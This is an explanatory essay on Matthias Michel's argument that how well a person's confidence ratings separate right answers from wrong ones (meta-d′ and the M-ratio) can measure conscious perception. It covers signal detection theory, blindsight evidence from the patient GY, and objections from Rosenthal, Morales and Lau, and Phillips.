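# Matthias Michel on confidence and metacognition as measures of consciousness

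## How confidence ratings are used to measure awareness

Matthias Michel is a philosopher of cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on the methods and foundations of consciousness research. In his 2023 review article, *Confidence in consciousness research*, he defends testing whether people consciously perceived something by checking how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

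In a standard experiment, a faint shape, such as a patch of stripes, flashes on a screen, and a second image (the mask) follows so quickly that it hides most of the first. Over hundreds of trials, the participant says whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. Suppose she gets 70% right but insists throughout that she saw nothing. Her brain clearly picked up something about the stripes, but her score alone doesn't show whether she saw them consciously.

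Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, trace this puzzle to an 1884 experiment in which Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow served as their own subjects. They felt a gentle pressure on a finger, then a slightly stronger or weaker one. They chose which was stronger and rated, from 0 to 3, the extent to which it seemed stronger than the other. Even on trials they rated 0, they chose correctly well over half the time. This result leaves open whether they felt the difference without being conscious of it or felt it faintly and reported it as nothing.

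### Three families of procedure

Michel sorts the available methods into three families. In visibility-based procedures, after each trial the participant reports directly whether she saw the stimulus, either by answering "seen" or "not seen" or by using a graded scale. The best-known scale is the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), which has four ratings: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear image" and "absolutely clear image". If she names the stripes' orientation better than chance while reporting no experience, researchers infer that she perceived the stripes unconsciously.

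In a confidence-based procedure, a participant rates how sure she is that her answer was right. If she identifies the stripes above chance but is no surer when she is right than when she is wrong, she does not know that she can do the task, and researchers infer that she was not conscious of the features that guided her answers.

In objective procedures, researchers take above-chance performance as the evidence of conscious perception and don't ask people about their experience. These measures became more popular after 1956, when the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that reports of awareness might reflect only how much evidence a person needs before saying they saw something. But Jimenez and colleagues point out that objective measures assume that being sensitive to information and being aware of it involve the same processes, which anyone who believes in unconscious perception denies.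 Michel believes in unconscious perception and cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex perform above chance on stimuli that they report not seeing. He therefore leaves objective procedures aside.

Michel also distinguishes what a person perceives from what her visual system merely registers. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond differently depending on which eye the light entered, but people cannot tell which eye it was, even after weeks of training. The information can still affect their attention, since an item shown to a different eye from its neighbours can draw attention to its location even though it looks just like them. Michel calls this sensory registration. It is unconscious by default, because nobody can consciously perceive a feature she does not perceive at all, and so it is fairly easy to demonstrate.

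Unconscious perception is harder to establish. The person herself must be sensitive to the feature in conditions where perceiving it feels to her just like not perceiving it. Michel assumes here that anyone who is sensitive to a feature perceives it. He calls his own argument for this weak because it depends on a disputed distinction between what a person does and what goes on inside her.

### Sensitivity and criterion

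Researchers measure the person's own sensitivity with signal detection theory, a model of perceptual decisions that separates how well an observer tells signal from noise from how readily she says "present". Neurons fire at varying rates even when the screen is blank, and the model represents this variation as a bell curve. A stimulus adds activity, which shifts the whole curve towards higher levels of activity. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′. Where the curves overlap, a given level of activity could have come from a stimulus or from noise alone, so the observer needs a criterion, a level above which she answers "present".

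Neither quantity is open to view, but both follow from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of stimulus trials on which she says "present", and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which she says the same. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

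Here c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes roughly 1, and 0.16 becomes roughly −1. A cautious observer with 69% hits and 7% false alarms and an eager one with 93% hits and 31% false alarms both have a d′ of about 2. They see equally well and differ only in their criterion, which is about 0.5 for the cautious observer and −0.5 for the eager one. Comparing their hit rates alone would wrongly suggest that the eager observer sees much better.

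The same calculation works for a choice between vertical and horizontal stripes, with one orientation treated as the signal and the other as the noise. It assumes that the two curves have the same spread. Michel grants that this is probably false in natural settings, where sensitivity varies from moment to moment.

### Why no single trial can be classified

When subjects say which way the stripes ran, they are doing a type-1 task, which is a judgment about the stimulus. Rating their confidence in that answer is a type-2 task, a judgment about the first judgment. It requires metacognition, the capacity to think about one's own mental states. The lowest rating usually means "complete guess".

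The obvious way to use confidence ratings, which Michel calls the naive view, is to take high confidence to mean that the participant was conscious of the stimulus and low confidence to mean that she was not. Michel thinks this view is disastrous for two reasons.

People sometimes give fluke confidence ratings. They press the wrong button, or they press "guess" because they have just pressed "confident" six times in a row or because the instructions told them to use the whole scale. Some press any button to get to the next trial.

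People also differ in metacognitive bias, the tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy. Some people are more confident by temperament, and incentives can also change the ratings people give. Michel imagines experimenters who pay him $100 each time he answers "guess". He would answer "guess" every time, and the naive view would imply that the money had made his perception unconscious. Michel objects that the payment would change his answers but not his perception.

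The naive view persists in a common laboratory practice where researchers sort trials into high and low confidence (or seen and unseen), then analyse the second group as if it contained the unconscious trials. Michel borrows a counterexample from the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, in which an unchanging stimulus appears repeatedly and a participant calls it visible 95% of the time. She can see it by any ordinary standard, but researchers following this practice would still search the remaining 5% of trials for unconscious perception. Those trials would consist largely of slips and of answers from unusually cautious people.

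Without the naive view, researchers can no longer hope to say whether a participant was conscious of the stimulus on any one trial. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain in statistical terms that a single rating cannot show whether a person is unsure because she lacks insight into her performance or because she is modest. Distinguishing the two requires many trials, each with an answer and a rating. Researchers therefore ask how closely a participant's confidence followed her accuracy in a given condition.

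### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Consider two observers, A and B, who each answer 80 of 100 trials correctly and mark every answer as "confident" or "not confident".

| Observer | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

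Suppose two subjects, A and B, each answer correctly on 80 of 100 trials. A is confident on 95 trials and B on 65. A's confidence does not help predict whether an answer is correct, since A is right 80% of the time whether confident or not. B is right on 92% of confident trials (60 of 65) and 57% of the others (20 of 35). A has the higher metacognitive bias and B the higher metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. The naive view, which treats more confidence as more awareness, would credit A with far more conscious perception.

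The last column shows a measure of that sensitivity, called AUROC2. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct answers given with confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of errors given with confidence. Researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and join the point to the corners of the graph at (0, 0) and (1, 1). AUROC2 is the area underneath. With a single point, it equals (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2. With a longer rating scale, researchers can draw the line between "confident" and "not confident" at each step in turn, which gives a curve with several points. An AUROC2 of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about accuracy.

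Simpler statistics mix up the two things that the example separates. Fleming and Lau show that a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy changes with how confident a person is overall. A "type-2 d′" computed from the type-2 rates is also unreliable, because the formula requires bell curves of equal spread and the evidence behind correct and incorrect answers does not form them.

AUROC2 has a weakness of its own in that it rises when the task gets easier. Maniscalco and Lau illustrate this with an observer who has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, and who is confident whenever her internal response lies more than one standard deviation from that criterion, on either side. She is confident on 59% of her correct answers and 14% of her errors, for a one-point area of about 0.73. If the stimulus becomes fainter, so that her d′ drops to 1, and she keeps the same rule, the rates become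 45% and 22%, and the area falls to about 0.61. The area falls because the evidence is poorer and strong but misleading responses make up a larger share of her errors, even though she is no worse at judging herself. At a d′ of 0, every correct answer is lucky, so her confidence cannot track accuracy.

AUROC2 depends partly on task performance. Michel compares it to a runner's unbeaten record, which means little if the runner races only against toddlers. This dependence is a serious defect for consciousness research, because participants usually perform worst on the stimuli they claim not to see. Researchers want to measure metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance.

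*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced the now standard method. It starts with an ideal observer who bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her answer. The further her internal response lies from the criterion, the more confident she is. Her d′ and criterion fix the whole type-2 curve, and reporting high confidence more or less readily only moves her along it. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and the curves do not overlap, so researchers can find the ideal curve that fits a real person's confidence data and read off its d′. This value, called meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those data.

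Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio. A participant with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.05 has an M-ratio of 0.7. With a neutral criterion, she gets about 77% of her answers right, but her confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal judge who gets about 70% right. Fleming and Lau describe this as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the sensory evidence available for the decision lost when she rates her confidence. Michel compares this to carrying water from one bucket to another. If the second bucket holds less than the first did, some water leaked, and the ratio shows how much.

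The ratio can also exceed 1, as Observer B's does. An ideal judge with B's accuracy and no bias towards either answer, who was confident on 75% of correct answers, would be confident on about 38% of errors. B was confident on only 25%. Michel mentions several ways this can happen. For example, evidence can keep accumulating after the type-1 answer, so people have more information when they rate their confidence. B's result could easily be luck, since the gap amounts to two or three trials out of 20 errors.

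Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing individuals. The M-ratio was much less affected by task difficulty than AUROC2, as intended. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUROC2 rose by an average effect size of 2.29 (Cohen's d, where 0.8 already counts as large), while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. But the M-ratio still varied somewhat with people's overall confidence, and the same people's scores on different days agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.42 even at 400 trials. It also becomes unstable as d′ approaches zero, because it is calculated by dividing by d′. Rahnev advises keeping d′ above 1, or roughly 69% correct, which is difficult when studying stimuli at the edge of visibility.

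Michel says an M-ratio of 0.7 could be read as "70% conscious" only in an imaginary world where metacognition misses nothing except unconscious sensory activity. In actual people, the same figure could come from random noise in the confidence ratings or from a standard for "confident" that shifts from trial to trial. Fleming and Lau note that meta-d′ cannot distinguish between these two causes.

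## Michel's case that metacognition tracks awareness

Michel thinks an M-ratio below 1 can be evidence about consciousness, even though it can have many causes. He argues that confidence-based procedures are valid for assessing consciousness, though probably quite inaccurate. A procedure is valid if it measures the intended property at all, and accurate if it measures that property well. A thermometer that always reads 14°C too high is a valid but inaccurate measure of temperature, and it is not a valid measure of Malawi's GDP. (Michel formally defines accuracy as the correlation between measured and true values. By that definition, a constant error would not make the thermometer inaccurate, but the distinction between validity and accuracy still holds.)

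### Four conditions for a perfect measure

Michel imagines a world in which metacognitive efficiency would measure consciousness perfectly. Four conditions hold there:

- Consciousness-Selectivity: unconscious sensory activity is a source of metacognitive inefficiency.
- Optimal Metacognition: when conscious sensory activity drives a person's answers, she judges those answers as well as an ideal observer would.
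- No Overflow: all her conscious sensory activity is available to her when she rates her confidence.
- No Hallucination: when she reports a stimulus that isn't there, the sensory activity behind the mistake is not conscious.

The procedure's validity depends only on Consciousness-Selectivity. If people judged their answers just as well when they perceived the stimulus unconsciously, the procedure could not distinguish conscious from unconscious perception. The other three conditions ensure its accuracy. Someone who judges her answers badly even when she plainly sees the stimulus will have a low M-ratio for reasons unrelated to unconscious perception, and so will someone whose hallucinations make her sure of wrong answers. If No Overflow fails, people may consciously see things that their confidence ratings don't reflect, and experimenters will mistake conscious perception for unconscious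 perception.

Michel thinks that Optimal Metacognition and No Hallucination obviously fail in the real world and that No Overflow is undecided. So he expects the procedure to be inaccurate, and his defence of its validity has to rest on Consciousness-Selectivity.

Michel starts with what he calls a brute intuition that people are more confident about a stimulus they feel they clearly saw than about one they feel they didn't see. He then hesitantly adds an argument from epistemology. Many philosophers hold that consciously seeing a square justifies the belief that there is a square, and that unconscious perception provides less justification or none. If justification varies with consciousness and confidence varies with justification, then a difference in consciousness should produce a difference in confidence.

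Michel himself doubts the first step. He cites a case from Berger and colleagues in which someone sitting in a crowded place feels watched, looks up and meets a stranger's eyes. An unconscious glimpse of the stranger may have both caused and justified her belief that she was being watched. Michel tends to agree, though he notes that the argument still works if unconscious perception justifies beliefs less strongly than conscious perception does. Both the intuition and the argument concern how confident people are, but the procedure depends on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so experiments have to establish the link between the two.

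### Evidence from hidden motion

Michel relies most on a 2014 experiment by Vlassova and colleagues. Participants watched a cloud of dots, most of them moving at random, and judged which way the rest were drifting. Before each cloud appeared, conspicuous moving dots shown to one eye suppressed a second set of dots shown to the other. The suppressed dots moved either at random or together, and on a direct test participants could not tell which. When the suppressed dots had moved in the same direction as the drifting dots in the cloud, participants judged that direction more accurately, but their confidence and meta-d′ stayed the same.

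Consciousness-Selectivity predicts this pattern, in which the hidden motion improves a person's answers but not their judgment of those answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motion raises d′ from 1.0 to 1.2 while meta-d′ stays at 0.8. The M-ratio then drops from 0.8 to 0.67.

The result is less secure than its place in the argument suggests. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, lists it among findings that mostly rest on one or a few papers and have not always been independently replicated. It also depends on finding no difference in meta-d′, and a noisy measure can easily miss a small difference. Michel classes the episode as sensory registration because participants had no sensitivity to the hidden motion itself. Consciousness-Selectivity covers registration too, but researchers want to use confidence when the person herself is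 sensitive to the feature, and information might reach her confidence more easily then.

Two members of Vlassova's team later obtained a contrary result that Michel does not discuss. Lufityanto, Donkin and Pearson (2016), in *Measuring Intuition*, showed people emotional images below the threshold of awareness while they judged the direction of visible motion. When the emotional tone of the images predicted that direction, people became more accurate, faster and more confident. A model that combined the visible motion with skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal, described the data well. Participants may therefore have felt a change in their own arousal without seeing its cause. Higher average confidence also doesn't prove that people's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that unconscious information never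 affects confidence. Michel needs only the weaker claim that it affects confidence less than it affects the answer.

### The bets of a blindsight patient

Blindsight offers a more direct comparison, because the same person can do the same task with and without reported awareness. Jimenez and colleagues describe post-decision wagering, a method that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey introduced in 2007. Participants bet on each answer instead of rating their confidence, and researchers interpret the bets as they would the ratings.

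The patient GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain and reports no visual experience of stationary stimuli on his right. According to Michel's account of the 2007 study, GY's bets tended to follow his accuracy when he was aware of the stimulus, both in his sighted field and when he reported awareness in his "blind" field. With fainter stimuli in the blind field, he still answered well above chance but bet much less profitably.

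Fleming and Dolan (2010) report in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* that GY bet high after only 48% of his correct answers in the blind field. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most people dislike losing money more than they like winning it, and may bet low even when they are fairly sure. Fleming and Dolan showed this in 13 healthy people, who decided whether a masked string of letters was a word. They then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which ranged from £1 to £10 across blocks. As the larger sum grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although their d′ for the words did not change.

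Most of the change was in the criterion for betting high. But with the briefest stimuli, people also seemed to get worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Dolan measured this ability with type-2 d′, which fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. If the ability really declined, raising the stakes alone can produce what looks like a loss of awareness. However, type-2 d′ can change merely because people become more cautious.

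A later experiment deals with much of this problem. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, equated GY's performance in the two fields by showing faint stimuli to the sighted field and high-contrast ones to the blind field. Discover reports his accuracy as about 75% in each field. He was still better at telling his right answers from his wrong ones in the sighted field. Michel adds that GY was willing to bet on his blind-field answers in both studies, so general caution cannot explain the difference.

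Szczepanowski (2010), in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished*, objects that the statistical test in the 2007 study could not allow for bets that are partly independent of accuracy. GY's poor betting might therefore accompany reduced awareness rather than none. This objection does little to weaken Michel's case, which requires only that metacognition be worse where awareness is lower.

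Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, objects that researchers who describe blindsight through confidence ratings assume without argument that confidence reveals visual experience. This assumption would make the evidence circular if confidence were the only sign that the blindsight patient GY lacked awareness. Michel answers that there are independent grounds for thinking he lacked it, including what patients report.

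A more serious limitation is that GY is one man with an unusual brain. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* (2026) reports that stroke patients' visual performance correlated strongly with their reported awareness before training, and concludes that the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of them. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether blindsight is unconscious perception or degraded conscious vision. If blindsight is degraded vision, GY's bets show that metacognition gets worse as experience gets dimmer. That would support using metacognition to compare levels of awareness, but not to establish that awareness is absent.

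### Healthy observers and judgments of absence

A similar pattern appears in people without brain damage. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (2011), De Lange and colleagues had 16 people make decisions about strongly or weakly masked arrows and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. With weak masking, people were 1.07 points more confident when right than when wrong. With strong masking, the gap was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. But this gap, like AUROC2, tends to grow as accuracy improves, so the comparison is less informative than one that holds accuracy constant.

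Michel also predicts that when people say no stimulus appeared, they should be bad at telling whether they are right or have missed one, if they experienced nothing in either case. Several research groups have found that metacognition is indeed much worse for "absent" answers than for "present" ones. The exception is when people miss a stimulus because something has drawn their attention away. Michel suggests that they can then notice their inattention and lower their confidence.

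Signal detection theory can also explain the asymmetry, without appealing to consciousness. If activity varies more on stimulus trials than on blank ones, some stimulus trials will produce very low activity. Low activity is then a poor guide to whether the screen was blank, and even an ideal observer would have trouble telling which of her "absent" answers were correct. The asymmetry therefore fits Michel's view but gives little reason to prefer it.

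He also points to the broad agreement between confidence and visibility ratings, though this argument is at most as strong as the case for trusting visibility ratings.

### Two experiments that point the other way

Michel admits that two studies raise serious problems for his view. In the first, Charles and colleagues (2013) flashed masked digits and asked participants whether each was higher or lower than five, then whether they had seen it, and then whether their first answer had been "correct" or an "error". Even on trials where participants said they had not seen the digit, they recognised their errors well above chance, and meta-d′ was higher than d′. If confidence depends on conscious perception, it should not track accuracy so well when people report seeing nothing.

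Michel blames the procedure. "Error" is not the same as "guess", since a person can be sure that she was wrong, and participants may have pressed "error" to show that they had changed their minds. They could have done so because sensory evidence keeps accumulating after the first answer. Some may also have been cautious about saying "seen", in which case the "unseen" trials would include digits they had consciously perceived.

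Part of this explanation already has support. Charles and colleagues hurried participants in one experiment but not in another, and the effect was much smaller without time pressure, as expected if late evidence produced it. Later work on masking also suggests that confidence draws on late processing. In one experiment in *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* (2024), a mask after the stimulus made confidence less efficient in a judgment of contrast but did not affect perceptual sensitivity. The data favoured an effect on efficiency by more than 1,000 to 1 and no effect on sensitivity by about 8 to 1.

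The rest of Michel's case is a prediction that the conflict will largely disappear if participants give their answer and their confidence at the same time, with "guess" as the lowest confidence rating.

However, late evidence alone is not enough to defend Consciousness-Selectivity. If the late evidence was unconscious, then unconscious evidence improved people's judgments of their own answers, and Michel says unconscious evidence should do this poorly. His defense works only if the late evidence was conscious or many trials were wrongly labeled "unseen", and the smaller effect without time pressure doesn't establish either.

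The masking result is also a problem for confidence-based procedures. Experimenters often use masks to make stimuli invisible. If a mask cuts off evidence that would otherwise have informed a person's confidence, it can lower metacognitive efficiency even when the person consciously saw the stimulus.

The second study, by Jachs and colleagues (2015), compared metacognition on trials that participants rated as seen or unseen, or as "brief glimpse" or "unaware". Awareness had no significant effect on meta-d′ in two of the three experiments and a small effect in the other. But d′ differed between aware and unaware trials. If d′ was higher on aware trials, as one would expect, a constant meta-d′ implies that metacognitive efficiency was lower when people were aware, which is the opposite of what Michel predicts.

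Michel replies that Jachs and colleagues told participants to treat confidence as relative and to use the whole scale equally on aware and unaware trials. Someone who saw the stimulus fairly well might therefore answer "guess" if she had seen others better, and someone who saw almost nothing might answer "sure" if she had seen even less on other trials. Michel predicts that awareness will affect metacognitive sensitivity if participants answer "guess" only when they think their answer was no better than chance. He cites no experiment that has tested this.

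Michel's reply is plausible, but it assumes that meta-d′ depends on where a person draws the line between "guess" and "sure". In theory it shouldn't, so a stricter line on aware trials and a looser one on unaware trials should have made no difference. In practice, meta-d′ does vary with overall confidence. Michel cites work by Shekhar and Rahnev in which metacognitive efficiency fell as people became stricter about reporting high confidence, which is the direction his reply requires. It is unknown whether the effect was large enough to hide a real influence of awareness.

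These disputes make it reasonable to doubt that metacognition is a valid measure of awareness. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli*, call the link between metacognitive sensitivity and awareness controversial and cite both studies. Dissociations also occur outside perception. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, asked 450 people whether stimuli fitted a set of rules. They used some of each person's answers to identify those performing at chance, then examined those people's remaining answers. Confidence still tracked accuracy, even though their decisions were no better than guessing. Confidence can evidently draw on information that does not guide the answer, so good metacognition need not come from consciously perceiving the relevant feature.

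### How accurate is accurate enough?

Even if Consciousness-Selectivity is true, a low M-ratio can have other causes. One is random noise that enters confidence ratings after the decision. Michel cites an experiment by Bang and colleagues that confirmed an odd consequence of this later noise, which is that reducing the noise in the sensory signal lowers metacognitive efficiency. A cleaner signal improves the answers more than the ratings, because the later noise still affects the ratings.

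Michel proposes judging each experiment separately. Experimenters can deal with a confounding factor by removing it, matching it between conditions, or showing that any remaining effect is too small to explain the result. For example, a participant who sees a stimulus but forgets it by the time she rates her confidence will look as though she perceived it unconsciously. Experimenters can partly remove this confound by having her give her answer and rating together, which leaves her little time to forget. Michel adds that forgetting is a problem for every procedure that relies on a response.

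Hallucinations are harder to remove, but they should make people confident in wrong answers, whereas unconscious perception should make them unsure of correct ones. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex lowered participants' metacognitive efficiency. Because the main change was more low confidence on correct trials, they favoured reduced visibility over hallucination as the explanation. Comparing two conditions also avoids the problem if neither is more likely to produce hallucinations.

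Overall confidence is harder to control. The M-ratio varies with it, and techniques that hide a stimulus also tend to lower it, so experimenters can't easily match confidence between a visible and a hidden stimulus. Michel calls this a big problem and says researchers can't do much about it at the moment.

For Michel, a procedure is accurate enough for a given purpose if a more accurate one would have led to the same conclusion. Galileo's telescope was very poor by modern standards, but it was accurate enough to find craters on the moon, because a better telescope would have found them too.

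The comparison with Galileo is imperfect, because we can now check his craters with a better telescope but have no better detector of consciousness against which to check confidence ratings. Michel addresses this problem in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2023). The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that researchers can't calibrate reports of experience, because calibration requires a second valid method and they treat introspection as the only one. Michel responds that calibration doesn't always require comparing methods. What he calls model-calibration requires a good account of how a procedure works and what distorts it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who describes introspection as "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", doubts that anyone could produce such an account of it.

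Confidence ratings may be easier to study than introspection in general, because researchers can model known sources of error, such as noise in the ratings, and calculate whether those errors could produce the observed drop in efficiency. Michel's standard is therefore usable, but a claim that an experiment was accurate enough can be no more secure than the model of its errors.

### Overflow and the burden of proof

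Michel leaves open whether people can use their conscious experiences when they judge their confidence, and modelling noise won't settle that. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people may consciously experience more than they can access for thought or report. If so, a participant might consciously see the stripes without being able to use that experience when she rates her confidence. Her poor metacognition would then show only that the experience was unavailable to her judgment.

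Michel replies that this objection applies to every procedure. Visibility ratings also miss whatever people can't report, and even d′ measures only information that people can use in a response. This is a good reason not to abandon confidence for visibility ratings, but it doesn't reduce the possible error.

His main reply is that daily life depends on trusting people when they say they don't experience something. Engineers trust viewers who say they see no flicker on a 60 Hz screen, doctors trust patients who say they feel no pain, and optometrists trust people who say they can't see part of an eye chart. If such reports were systematically wrong, these practices would fail. So anyone who thinks that people are often unaware of their own experiences needs an argument for it. Michel accepts that there may be one for stimuli outside attention, where Block and others most often think overflow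 occurs, and he advises against relying on reports about those stimuli.

It is fair to ask for evidence that overflow happens when people attend to a stimulus and report on it at once, since its being possible doesn't show how often it happens. But Michel's everyday examples are not evidence against it. A screen would sell just as well if viewers had a faint experience of flicker that they could neither notice nor mention, and a doctor would treat a patient with an unreportable pain like one with no pain. The success of these practices shows that reports are good enough for the decisions people base on them. It doesn't show whether reports leave out some of what people experience, which is the point in dispute. That question is hardest to settle for brief, masked stimuli, which researchers most need to classify.

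## Rival views: direct reports of seeing, and distrust of reports

### The case for asking people what they saw

Confidence is an indirect guide to what someone experienced, and the obvious alternative is to ask them what they saw. The philosopher David Rosenthal defended such direct reports in 2019, arguing that confidence ratings have little advantage over them and that confidence and awareness do not always go together. Morales and Lau (2022), in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, set out his objections and answer them.

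Rosenthal argues that a person can have a distinct experience of something in her peripheral vision but no confidence about what it is. The reverse happens in some blindsight patients, who "feel" a movement in their blind field but insist that they don't see it. Rosenthal considers this feeling a kind of thought. If it made a patient's confidence track her accuracy, researchers would credit her with conscious vision that she denies having.

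The best-known figures supporting direct reports come from a 2010 experiment by Sandberg and colleagues. According to Michel, people who chose the lowest rating on the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), "no experience", were right 27.9% of the time, just above chance, while those who chose the lowest confidence rating were right 36.6% of the time. PAS ratings also correlated better with accuracy than confidence ratings did. This suggests that people who call an answer a guess have often seen something faintly. If so, researchers who relied on confidence would mistake weak conscious perception for unconscious perception.

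### What Morales and Lau reply

Morales and Lau accept Rosenthal's description of peripheral vision but distinguish confidence about what an object is from confidence that it is there. People are poor at identifying objects in the periphery, so they should have little confidence in their identifications. But they readily report that something is there, and are likely to be highly confident of it. Experience and confidence agree as long as both concern the same question.

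Their answer about blindsight is weaker. They doubt that the patients' feeling is wholly non-visual, since it would presumably stop if the patients closed their eyes, and they add that it may be a conscious experience even if it isn't visual. But vision researchers want to know whether the patient consciously saw the movement, and a conscious hunch doesn't establish that. Michel grants that gut feelings could hide some unconscious perception, but he thinks the effect is small because strong gut feelings would often raise meta-d′ to d′ or above, which is uncommon. That shows only that gut feelings rarely outweigh the factors that make confidence less accurate.

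Morales and Lau add the problem case of someone who knows that 70% of the stimuli are of type A. She could close her eyes, answer "A" and be fairly confident. If she always did this, her confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, and AUROC2 would be 0.5. But suppose she answered "A" with high confidence on a random half of the trials and "B" with low confidence on the rest. She would be confident on 70% of her correct answers and 30% of her errors, so her AUROC2 would be 0.7 even though her eyes were shut. Michel therefore advises experimenters to avoid unequal proportions of stimuli and to give no feedback during the main task. Morales and Lau recommend direct reports where prior knowledge might affect confidence.

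They argue that the choice makes little difference in most experiments because the two kinds of rating give similar results. Rosenthal cites a brain-recording study by Li and colleagues in which activity related to awareness lasted longer than activity related to confidence. Morales and Lau object that participants rated their confidence in their report of seeing, not in their answer about the stimulus. Participants also performed differently on the aware and unaware trials that the study compared, so stronger signals could explain part of the contrast.

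Since the ratings are so similar, Morales and Lau prefer confidence ratings because they are more convenient. The question "How likely are you to be right?" means the same in a test of vision, hearing or memory, and experimenters can check the answer against the person's accuracy. They can also train animals to rate their confidence. Michel likewise counts comparison across tasks and species as an advantage. But while a monkey's ratings can show that it judges its own answers well, they are evidence of consciousness only if unconscious perception impairs those judgments in monkeys too. Michel's main evidence for that link comes from people, who can say what they saw.

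Rosenthal also holds that being conscious does not make a mental state more useful, which would leave no strong link between consciousness and confidence. Morales and Lau reply that a person who glimpses a 5, and can tell from the experience how similar it looks to other digits, should be much less sure of her answer when choosing between 5 and 3 than between 5 and 1. They suggest that this knowledge of similarity comes with conscious perception. That would explain why people are better at judging whether their answers are right when they see consciously, but the only experimental support they offer is the difference between the blindsight patient GY's two visual fields.

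### Seeing a colour but not an orientation

Michel's more ambitious reply is that direct reports often concern something other than the feature being tested. Suppose a participant must say which way some faint coloured stripes run, and on one trial she sees a flash of red but no stripes. If asked how confident she is in her answer, she should say "guess", because the colour doesn't help her with the task. If asked whether she saw the stimulus, she may well say "seen". If her answer about the orientation is correct, an experimenter might then conclude that she consciously saw the orientation, when she consciously saw only the colour.

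Michel uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for treating evidence that someone was conscious of something as evidence that she was conscious of the feature the task depends on. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS) encourages this fallacy. Its usual instructions describe a "brief glimpse" as a feeling that something appeared, without any content the person could specify. A participant who follows them should choose "brief glimpse" when she saw a flash but no orientation, yet most researchers count such trials as conscious.

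Experiments support parts of this argument. Koivisto and Neuvonen (2020) found that people can report seeing the colour of a masked stimulus without seeing its orientation. Mazzi and colleagues (2016) found that people often chose the rating "brief glimpse" when they identified the relevant feature only at chance. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that visibility ratings rose with the strength of the stimulus even when people answered wrongly, whereas confidence followed accuracy more closely. Michel concedes that irrelevant features influence confidence too, because a vivid colour is a good sign that the stripes were also easy to see.

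Given the fallacy, Michel can read Sandberg's figures another way. Someone who saw a flash but no shape would choose "brief glimpse" on the PAS and "guess" on a confidence scale. If she had perceived the shape unconsciously, her correct answers would raise accuracy in the "guess" category and leave the "no experience" category close to chance. The 8.7-percentage-point gap might then be unconscious perception that the PAS missed.

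The figures fit both readings, since people who consciously but faintly perceived the shape would produce the same gap if they were too cautious to call their answer more than a guess. A defender of the PAS could add that a partial experience of a shape is still a visual experience, even if the person can't say what the shape was. It would help to ask people how visible the shape itself was. Michel recommends such instructions but doubts they would be enough, because participants decide for themselves how to use a scale.

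### Cautious answers

Sceptics raise a different objection, which applies to both confidence and visibility ratings. A participant who says "not seen" may have had an experience too weak to meet her criterion for saying "seen". Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, illustrates this with a person who earns $1 each time she correctly says that a stimulus was present and loses $100 each time she says so wrongly. If saying "absent" costs her nothing, she should say "present" only when she is more than 99% sure. She will therefore say "absent" for many stimuli that she can detect.

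Real experiments don't use such extreme payments, but Phillips points out that instructions, tiredness and guesses about the purpose of the study can all move a criterion. He concludes that the problem affects every report-based study of unconscious perception in neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to respond to one side of space. He thinks it also affects comparable studies of blindsight. Elizabeth Irvine goes further in a passage that Michel quotes in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, saying that "abandoning the muddle altogether" increasingly looks like the reasonable response to the repeated mistakes of research based on introspection.

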